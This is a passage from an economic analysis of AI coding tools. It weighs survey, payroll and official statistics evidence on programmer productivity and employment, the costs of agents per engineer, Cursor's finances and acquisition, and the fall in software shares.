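RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) adds that heavier users reported better code, better products and more time on valuable work, but about the same friction and burnout. RedMonk doubts that people can judge some of these things accurately or will admit to their employer that they are falling behind. Respondents enthusiastic about AI may also rate everything about their work more highly. This bias would not explain why heavier users report less stability, so that finding is probably more trustworthy than the favourable ones. More releases would not explain it either, because DORA measures failures and urgent repairs as a share of all releases.

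DORA's 2025 survey predates the agents that appeared late that year. More recent evidence comes from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. Main code was passing its tests more often than at the start of the year, and programmers were fixing failures sooner. Test runs on unfinished changes had grown by 40 per cent, yet most teams were not delivering any faster. The records cover only CircleCI's customers, and a change that passes its tests may still fail after release.

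In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked how much people trust AI's output. The answers are below.

| When respondents trust AI | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

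Stack Overflow gets 87 per cent by adding up every answer that expresses some trust in AI, and calls this a huge increase from 31 per cent a year earlier. But the question's wording differed between the two surveys, and the new total includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work, so it is poor evidence that trust has nearly tripled. The sample also isn't random, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

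The need to check AI's output may also explain what programmers use it for. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent use AI to write code in areas they know well, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. In METR's first trial, AI slowed programmers down more on familiar kinds of task. They may still prefer to use it on such tasks because they can spot its mistakes more easily.

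### How programmers and executives can both be sincere

Executives report much smaller effects than programmers do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the companies used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent saw no effect on employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent.

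This sample is much better than METR's. The surveys aimed to represent each country's companies, and central banks backed three of the four, which helped to recruit busy executives. In the American and British surveys, recruiters telephoned people to confirm their jobs before inviting them, and nobody was paid. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80 per cent of respondents to paid online surveys of such specialised groups were impostors.

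But the executives came from nearly every industry, and programmers are a small part of most companies. Suppose 40 of a company's 1,000 employees are programmers, and each now produces 1.5 times as much value. That is like adding 20 programmers, or 2 per cent more staff. Even if the company sold all the extra work, an executive could easily miss a 2 per cent rise amid the usual ups and downs of sales. At a software company with 400 programmers among its 1,000 employees, the same gain would be like adding 200 people, which would be hard to overlook.

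The two surveys also measured productivity differently. Yotzov and colleagues defined it as sales per employee, while METR's respondents could count anything their team found valuable, including research that isn't sold. A new feature adds nothing to sales while it waits for review, and after its release it may only keep customers from leaving for a rival that has added it too.

Sales can also take time to catch up. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a "productivity paradox" like those that followed earlier general-purpose technologies. They think a delay in revenue probably explains it. AI may also reduce output at first. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DORA report from May 2026 describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by a rise.

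Many companies have also changed little about how they work. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption at most firms as widespread but shallow, with most spending going to subscriptions. The executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Their answers also covered three years, and coding agents did not exist for most of that time. By contrast, METR's main questions were about work done with the tools of early 2026.

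Programmers who report a personal gain often see less benefit for their team. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69 per cent of agent users said agents had made them more productive, but only 17 per cent saw better collaboration, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

The executives' answers are good evidence that AI had not visibly changed most companies by the start of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about software companies, where executives would have more programmers to observe. Executives in information and communications, the sector that includes software, expected larger productivity gains than executives in most other sectors.

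## Payroll and hiring data

Most executives in the four-country survey saw no effect of AI on employment. Payroll and hiring records allow a more direct check. Programming is a good occupation to start with because AI is most capable there, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

Higher productivity creates programming jobs only if cheaper software increases sales enough to outweigh the labour saved. Suppose AI lets 100 programmers build 150 features a year instead of 100, and the price falls by a third. If customers then buy 200 features a year, about 133 programmers are needed, but if they buy only 120, 80 are needed. The number of programmers employed therefore can't show by itself how much more productive AI has made them.

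In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), the economist James Bessen argues that demand for software has so far grown fast enough to create jobs. He reports that software output per American developer, adjusted for prices, grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so companies needed more developers. The United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out.

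Demand may not always grow this fast. In the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour needed to make cloth, but people bought so much more cloth once it was cheaper that textile employment grew for decades. By the mid-twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Bessen thinks software is still far from that point. But his evidence comes mostly from decades in which productivity rose by about 4 per cent a year, and companies may need time to think of new products if productivity suddenly rises much faster.

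### Fewer new coding jobs than expected

Even a record number of developers could be lower than it would have been without AI. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto tried to estimate the difference using the monthly household survey behind official US employment statistics. They counted as coders everyone in occupations that rely heavily on programming, including web developers and database administrators. This gives about 5.7 million people, more than twice Bessen's number of developers.

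Coder employment grew by nearly 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 per cent afterwards. Some of the slowdown could reflect weak growth in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. If an industry with 1,000 workers, 100 of them coders, grows by 10 per cent, it should have 110 coders. If it has only 104, something has probably affected coders in particular.

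Relative to this benchmark, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it, which comes to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who would have become coders presumably found other work and AI was not the only thing that changed. They found no consistent slowdown in the occupations that use AI least, which makes a general change in the economy a less likely explanation. However, when they made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

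The growth Bessen finds among developers is compatible with the slowdown Crane and Soto find among all coders, because developers are less than half of coders and other coding jobs may have stagnated. Some of the growth may also come from people changing job titles, since the number of people called "computer programmers" has been falling for decades.

Job advertisements fell much more sharply than employment. Crane and Soto report that software developer openings on the job site Indeed dropped by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat from 2024 and were edging up by early 2026.

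### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is eliminating jobs concerns workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payroll for companies with over 26 million American workers. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. To keep changes in ADP's client base from affecting the results, they included only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at those firms.

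The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

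Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

The first version of the study reported a decline of 13 per cent, using a model that adjusted for changes at each firm. A simpler measure now shows a gap of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have improved how they match job titles to occupations since the first version, and the firm-adjusted estimates were sensitive to these changes. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the revision, they write that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

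According to a newsletter by Sivan, the first version found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20 per cent between October 2022 and July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, still showed large declines in that age group in July 2026. Employment had fallen modestly among slightly older developers and grown among the rest.

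The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, fewer young workers have been leaving their jobs, and departures fell at least as much among those most exposed to AI as among those least exposed. If layoffs had caused the gap, departures would have fallen less among the most exposed workers.

The most direct evidence for AI as a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly collaborate. The link weakens steadily with workers' age. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But it is not proof, because jobs made up of tasks that are easy to hand over may also be easier to cut in a downturn or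 send abroad.

The sample also has few small firms and no new ones, so it would miss young programmers who went to start-ups. A large government survey shows a gap of 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups of young workers from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, which include most of the software industry, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to young American workers in general, but the payroll data look more reliable for the kind of office work that includes programming.

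### Danish firms with and without chatbots

Exposure studies compare occupations that could use AI with those that could not, whether or not a particular employer has adopted it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) allows a closer comparison. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to government records of their pay, hours and jobs. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers.

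One study compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release among workers who used chatbots and similar workers who did not. The average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent by December 2024. The study found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations or among people who used chatbots every day.

Denmark has also seen a decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not cut more young workers, or hire fewer of them, than other workplaces. If chatbots were replacing juniors, the decline should have been larger where employers had adopted them. This is probably the best evidence against attributing the decline in the American payroll data to AI.

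About 40 per cent of workers in the comparison workplaces had used chatbots at work, even though their employers did nothing to promote them. Comparing workplaces would also miss any effect that reached every firm, such as managers everywhere putting off hiring until they knew what AI could do. The records end in December 2024, just before synchronous agents arrived, so they don't cover any effect agents have had on jobs since.

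### White-collar jobs in general

The shortage of new jobs extends well beyond software. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios article, describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

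The report attributes the gap mainly to reduced hiring, which matches the payroll data on young workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The report lists AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. It covers more than software, so it offers little evidence about coding tools. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before the pandemic. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US exists to help workers through AI-related job losses and that its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

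### Rival explanations

Several other things could have reduced hiring around the same time. To test some of them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then adjusted for other differences between those occupations. They used firms with records going back to 2018. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

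| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, most v. least exposed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay staff now for products that will earn money years later, as much of the software business does. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT's release.

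Interest rates are a good explanation for the start of the hiring slump but a weaker one for its length. Adjusting for them leaves the gap in the table unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the adjustment may miss some of the effect on software, because it relies on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make or build things.

Employment in the industries with the most coders grew by 3.8 per cent a year before the pandemic and 4.7 per cent a year from February 2020 to October 2022, then shrank by 1 per cent a year. Crane and Soto found that by mid-2025 these industries employed about as many people as they would have if their pre-pandemic growth had continued, so a correction after excess hiring is enough to explain the total. It doesn't explain why coders lost ground to other staff in the same industries, unless companies had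 hired too many coders in particular, which this comparison can't rule out.

The payroll data on young workers are harder to explain as a correction of earlier gains. Their employment in AI-exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on other occupations by mid-2020, but had lost that lead by November 2022. A correction alone should have stopped there, but employment in the exposed occupations has since fallen about 17 points below its old position relative to the others.

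**Tax.** Until 2022, American companies could immediately deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable profit. The law then changed, and they had to spread the deduction over at least five years. A young company that spent all its income on programmers could owe tax on a profit it didn't have. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the change had reduced research spending and another, covering more firms and years, that found no cut in companies' own research.

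Crane and Soto found nearly the same slowdown for coders outside the software business as in coder-heavy industries, 3.0 percentage points a year against 3.6. If tax were the main cause, the slowdown should be much smaller outside the software business, where companies spend less on software development. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap for young workers hardly changed when they left out all computer occupations, so tax can't explain the weak hiring of young people in other jobs exposed to AI. It could still have reduced the hiring of programmers, whom that comparison leaves out.

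**Offshoring and remote work.** American payrolls do not include staff abroad, so a job that moves to India looks the same in these data as one that AI replaced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which would also be hard to send abroad. Programming is easy to do from anywhere, so this result doesn't rule out offshoring as a cause of weak hiring in software.

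Remote work could also hurt juniors by making it harder for them to learn from colleagues. Lambert and Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied this method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the share of juniors among new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

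**Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and no other adjustment makes a large difference. This result is hard to interpret because exposed occupations employ many more graduates, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

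### Whether the timing fits

The first and largest fall in job postings for developers came in 2022 and 2023, when the only AI coding tools were autocomplete and early chatbots. The Copilot trials from those years found that output rose by perhaps a quarter, with wide margins of error, and many programmers who had access to Copilot didn't use it. These tools are very unlikely to have halved the demand for new developers within two years.

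The later slowdown is easier to connect with AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, in a February 2026 version of the payroll study, the decline for young workers became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of controls, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. The gap Crane and Soto measured between actual and expected coder employment also widened noticeably only in mid-2024. A formal test put the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT, but Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the pandemic.

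Even in mid-2024, capable agents were still months away, so companies may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that thinks it will soon need fewer programmers has a reason to stop recruiting before its current ones become more productive. A fall in hiring for that reason would be an effect of AI, but not evidence that AI had already raised productivity.

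There is no sign so far that the arrival of agents made the decline steeper. If agents were now replacing young workers on a large scale, the gap should have started to grow faster in 2025. It took 32 months to reach 15 per cent, or just under half a percentage point a month, then grew slightly more slowly, by 4 points in the next 11 months. These figures cover all exposed occupations, and rounding could hide a modest change of pace.

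### Pay and experience

Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. If companies wanted fewer programmers, pay might be expected to fall too.

Average pay can mislead when the mix of staff changes. Suppose a company has six senior programmers on $150,000 and four juniors on $80,000, an average of $122,000. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $132,500, although nobody has had a raise. This effect may partly explain why base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, a difference that has since shrunk.

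To reduce this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Pay grew a little more slowly for those who stayed in exposed jobs, at all ages, while starting pay for young workers had no clear link to exposure. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a good part of many programmers' income, so they would not show a cut in either.

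*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse of the payroll study. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in those that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest among low-paid service workers, and the highest earners saw no significant change, so the slowdown probably has little to do with programmers.

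Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Experience may therefore matter more than before. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, while a senior programmer also knows why an old system works the way it does. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this link is no longer significant after adjusting for the share of graduates. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this link remains significant after the same adjustment.

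## Prices, spending and competition in the software industry

Market data can help show whether software has become cheaper to make and who keeps any saving, which employment figures don't show. But they mix results, such as a company's revenue, AI bill and prices, with expectations, such as share prices, takeover values and spending forecasts. These expectations can fall by a third before customers change what they buy.

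### What companies pay per engineer

Coding tools used to cost a flat monthly fee that was tiny compared with a developer's salary. Model companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and agents use far more of them than those earlier tools. An agent may read fifty files and retry a failing test ten times before it finishes a job, and every attempt adds to the bill.

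Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, collected details of this spending from 15 technology companies in April 2026 and found that it varied widely. A senior developer quoted in Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, worked at a games studio of about 5,000 people where $200 a month per programmer seemed too expensive. At a financial technology company of the same size, some programmers were spending $500 a day on Claude Code. *AI dev tools*, which draws on a survey by the newsletter, puts the common plans at $100 to $200 per engineer per month. About 30 per cent of respondents had hit the usage limits on their plans, and several said that they were still experimenting and had no set way to measure the results of their spending.

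Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding by April, according to Morelli's *Uber blew its entire 2026 AI coding budget in four months*. Claude Code cost the company between $150 and $2,000 a month per engineer, Silicon Canals reports. Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) mentions about 1,800 code changes a week written entirely by an in-house agent. But Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, could not connect the spending to features that riders or drivers received. The overspending shows only that Uber forecast usage badly, and the tools may have contributed to features without anyone tracing the connection. Still, outsiders should be careful about assuming a benefit if Uber, with all its data, can't find one.

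Sellers have changed their prices too, because they lose money on heavy users who pay a flat fee. The Decoder reported that a $200 Claude Code subscription could consume up to $5,000 of computing in a month. According to the Live in the Future blog post *The Jevons Paradox Has Arrived*, GitHub began charging for Copilot by use on 1 June 2026, and a Microsoft division with roughly 5,000 engineers cancelled its Claude Code licences after using up its annual budget within months. Early prices therefore understated the cost of making software with agents, because sellers were subsidising heavy users.

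The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. According to Silicon Canals, that salary is a global average of about $2,000 a month, which is lower than an American reader might assume. AI coding costs for Uber's heaviest users had already reached that figure.

### When the bill pays for itself

Suppose an engineer earns $160,000 and costs the employer a total of S = $200,000 a year, including taxes and benefits. If the yearly AI bill is B, the cost of each unit of work stays the same when output rises by B/S. Any larger gain makes the work cheaper. The last column below repeats the calculation for an engineer who costs $24,000 a year, roughly the salary in Gartner's forecast.

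| AI bill | Cost per year | Gain needed at $200,000 | Gain needed at $24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a month | $2,400 | 1.2% | 10% |
| $2,000 a month | $24,000 | 12% | 100% |
| $500 a day for 230 days | $115,000 | 58% | 479% |

A well-paid engineer is almost certain to recoup the cost of an ordinary plan, but might not recoup $500 a day. The technical workers METR surveyed put their value gain at 1.4 to 2 times, a rise of 40 to 100 per cent, so spending $500 a day would pay off at the top of that range and lose money at the bottom. If releases are a better guide, the 20 per cent increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found with synchronous agents would cover $2,000 a month but fall far short of $500 a day.

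A bill can also pass this test on average while much of it is wasted. If the first $200 a month raises the engineer's output by 20 per cent and the next $1,800 raises it by another 3 points, the full $24,000 over a year buys work worth $46,000, but the extra $21,600 buys only $6,000 of that. Companies that compare total spending with total output will miss this waste, which is probably the best argument for the caps some of them are now considering.

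AI spending can replace wages or come on top of them, depending on how a company uses the productivity gain. Ten engineers at $200,000 each cost $2 million. If each uses $24,000 of AI and produces 25 per cent more, eight of them can do the work of ten for $1.79 million, a saving of about 10 per cent. If the company keeps all ten, each feature is cheaper by the same 10 per cent, but total spending rises to $2.24 million, and the company is better off only if somebody wants the extra features. Companies are exceeding their budgets while the number of coders is still growing slowly, so for now most AI spending seems to come on top of wages.

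### Toolmakers and their suppliers

The economic change has been clearest at the companies that sell coding tools. Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million at the start of 2025 to over $2 billion about a year later. Its costs also grew, and a column in The Information reported a gross margin of minus 23 per cent for the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning that Cursor spent $1.23 on the direct costs of serving customers for each dollar of revenue. Some start-ups, including Cursor, also count part of the cost of running AI models as marketing, which raises the reported gross margin without changing the overall loss.

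Newcomer notes that subscription software companies routinely have gross margins of 70 to 80 per cent. Serving one more customer costs the maker of a payroll program almost nothing, but the maker of a coding agent pays for computing on every request. Newcomer traced Cursor's losses in 2025 mostly to individual subscribers who used far more than their fee covered. Corporate contracts did better because they charged partly by use.

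Cursor also came to compete with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of the company by 鲍, cites an employee's account that Cursor's purchases once made up 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then released Claude Code, which its executives had privately described to Cursor's managers as more of a research project. By February 2026 Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, about half a billion more than Cursor.

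It was hard for Cursor to compete with Anthropic, its supplier, because Anthropic could sell its own computing below the price it charged everyone else. To match Anthropic's $200 plan, Cursor would have had to buy the same model use at the going rate. Cursor responded by building its own Composer models on the open Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and by sending easier requests to cheaper models. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, thinks these changes had given Cursor a slight gross profit by April 2026. By then, corporate buyers supplied about 60 per cent of Cursor's revenue.

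Anthropic also depends on its rivals. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). All three are also investors in Anthropic and suppliers of its computing, so they are paid for the computing and also collect a fee on the marketplace sales.

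### SpaceX buys Cursor

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. In April, an agreement with Cursor gave SpaceX the choice of buying the company for $60 billion or paying $10 billion for joint work on training models. SpaceX chose to buy Cursor and completed the acquisition on 14 August, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November but kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools.

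Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns successive stages of production, here the computing, the model and the tool. The owner no longer pays a rival's profit margin on every request. It also gets a record of how programmers work with agents, which is useful for training. Elon Musk has credited a marked improvement in recent versions of Grok to large amounts of Cursor data.

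SpaceX may lose the neutrality between models that led many programmers to choose Cursor. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, argues that this neutrality was part of Cursor's appeal, and that a rival's decision about access could now determine whether the purchase pays off. OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, with payments that may reach $3.1 billion a month, and either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic and SpaceX can therefore hurt each other, which may keep them doing business together.

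The $60 billion that SpaceX paid for Cursor is weak evidence of what coding tools are worth. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so the figure depends on investors' guesses about SpaceX's future as well as a guess about Cursor's. PitchBook (2026) saw the deal as another large expense for an AI business with "no clear path to competitive parity" with the leading laboratories.

Cursor's revenue is better documented. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), citing SpaceX's financial filing, puts it at $608 million for the 48 days from the completion of the purchase to the end of September. That is about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times annual sales. Sacra had estimated the annual rate at $4 billion in May, up from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. If that estimate was about right, Cursor's growth slowed sharply over the summer, although the two figures may not measure revenue in the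 same way.

### The fall in software shares

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and on 30 January it released 11 free plug-ins for it, each aimed at a particular white-collar job. Investors sold shares in companies that offer software by subscription (SaaS). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) reported that an index of large American software companies had lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January. According to *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, a widely held fund of software shares fell 32 per cent from its September 2025 peak.

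Investors had several reasons to worry. A general agent might do the work of a specialised product. Customers might use coding agents to build their own replacement. Most business software is also priced per user. If AI lets a client run its sales department with 80 people instead of 100, the seller loses a fifth of that client's fees, even if the product is as useful as ever.

Share prices could fall before any of this appeared in sales. A simple formula values a company at its yearly profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the long-term rate at which they expect profit to grow. With a required return of 10 per cent and expected growth of 5 per cent, the company is worth 20 times its profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3 per cent, it is worth 14.3 times its profit, a fall of 29 per cent, which is close to the actual fall in software shares.

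*The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* discusses an objection from Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America. Investors were marking down big cloud companies in case their spending on AI earned too little, and software companies in case AI destroyed their business. The article concludes that "both cannot be true", but they can. AI could be good enough to replace a lot of software and still earn its makers little, if competition forces them to sell it cheaply. The benefit would then go to customers. Investors may also have been unsure which outcome to expect, and a moderate chance of each is enough to lower both groups of shares.

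The actual test is whether customers leave or pay less. Software companies track this with net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers pay this year as a percentage of what they paid last year. It changes slowly. If contracts last three years, about a third come up for renewal each year, so if one client in ten cancelled at renewal, the seller would lose only about 3 per cent of its revenue in the first year. Neither the crash nor healthy sales through 2026 would therefore settle whether the investors were right.

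Makers of coding tools are already moving away from charging per user. GitHub's switch to charging by use and Cursor's mixed corporate contracts were responses to computing costs, not to clients needing fewer users. A payroll software company has no such costs pushing it to change unless it adds its own agents.

### New firms and home-made software

Cursor is the obvious example of a small new firm taking on established companies. It had about 700 employees when its revenue was running at $2.7 billion a year, or nearly $4 million per employee. That ratio exaggerates what the team achieved, because only a few months earlier Cursor's computing and other direct costs had exceeded its revenue. A company that passes its income on to a model supplier can have very high sales per employee without producing much itself.

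There are some signs of smaller teams. SpaceX says that a small group of engineers, product managers and designers used many agents at once to rewrite Grok Build's main agent window in weeks, when it had expected the job to take months. SpaceX sells the tool, and the comparison is with its own forecast. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, adds that checking the work is becoming the biggest bottleneck. There is less evidence that new competitors are entering the market on a broad scale. The number of new iPhone applications has roughly doubled, but their total use has not grown, and applications without users put little pressure on prices.

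Customers who build their own software could matter more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex each week rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations. These multiples mostly reflect a low starting point, since Codex was then a new tool made for programmers, and don't show how large the total is. Within OpenAI, where staff in every department had used AI heavily from the start, the rise was 12-fold.

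OpenAI also looked at what its own staff did with Codex. Among people in business functions, over a quarter of this work was engineering or coding, measured by the amount of text the model produced. They automated chores, converted data and built small tools. OpenAI's recruiters and lawyers have unusually easy access to agents and to the engineers who make them, so this share is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical office would see. The figures also don't show what the home-made tools replaced. It could have been a paid subscription, but also a spreadsheet, a request to the IT department that nobody would have answered, or nothing.

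For a client firm, the cost of maintaining software usually matters more than the cost of building it. Suppose a company with 50 staff pays $40 per user per month for scheduling software, or $24,000 a year. With an agent, the $200,000 engineer builds a substitute in three weeks, for about $12,500. If maintenance then takes a tenth of the engineer's time, it costs another $20,000 a year. The company loses money in the first year and saves $4,000 in each later one, which is hardly worth the risk. With 500 staff, the subscription costs $240,000 a year, and building a substitute looks very attractive. Sellers of simple products to large clients are therefore the most at risk. They may have to cut prices even if nobody builds anything, because a client who could plausibly build a replacement can ask for a discount.

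### Prices and productivity in official statistics

Official figures should eventually settle some of this. Statisticians measure an industry's real output by adjusting its revenue for price changes, and its labour productivity by dividing real output by hours worked. The table combines three US Bureau of Labor Statistics series for software publishers, the companies that make and sell software: *Labor Productivity for Information*, *Real Sectoral Output for Information* and *Hourly Compensation for Information*. The change in hours follows from the first two.

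| Year | Real output | Hours worked | Output per hour | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +15.3% | +14.7% | +0.5% | −8.8% |
| 2023 | +11.4% | +4.2% | +6.9% | +4.4% |
| 2024 | +3.8% | −0.2% | +4.0% | +7.6% |
| 2025 | +12.1% | −0.7% | +12.9% | +12.6% |

Productivity growth of 12.9 per cent in 2025 is extraordinary for this industry. In 2024, output per hour was only 5 per cent above its 2017 level, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics index. Productivity jumped in 2025 because companies stopped adding hours, not because output grew unusually fast. Output grew by an average of about 8 per cent a year over 2024 and 2025, slower than in either of the two years before. Companies may have managed without adding hours because of AI, or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic and could now grow without recruiting.

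Labour cost per unit of output hardly changed in 2025 because hourly pay rose as fast as productivity. Part of the rise in pay could come from companies hiring fewer juniors. The best agents arrived too late in the year to affect these figures much.

The productivity figures are uncertain. A nearly identical series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics last updated in June 2026 puts 2023 productivity growth at 0.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent in the August version. A revision of that size to the 2025 figure would remove half of the apparent boom. The pay figures also date from June.

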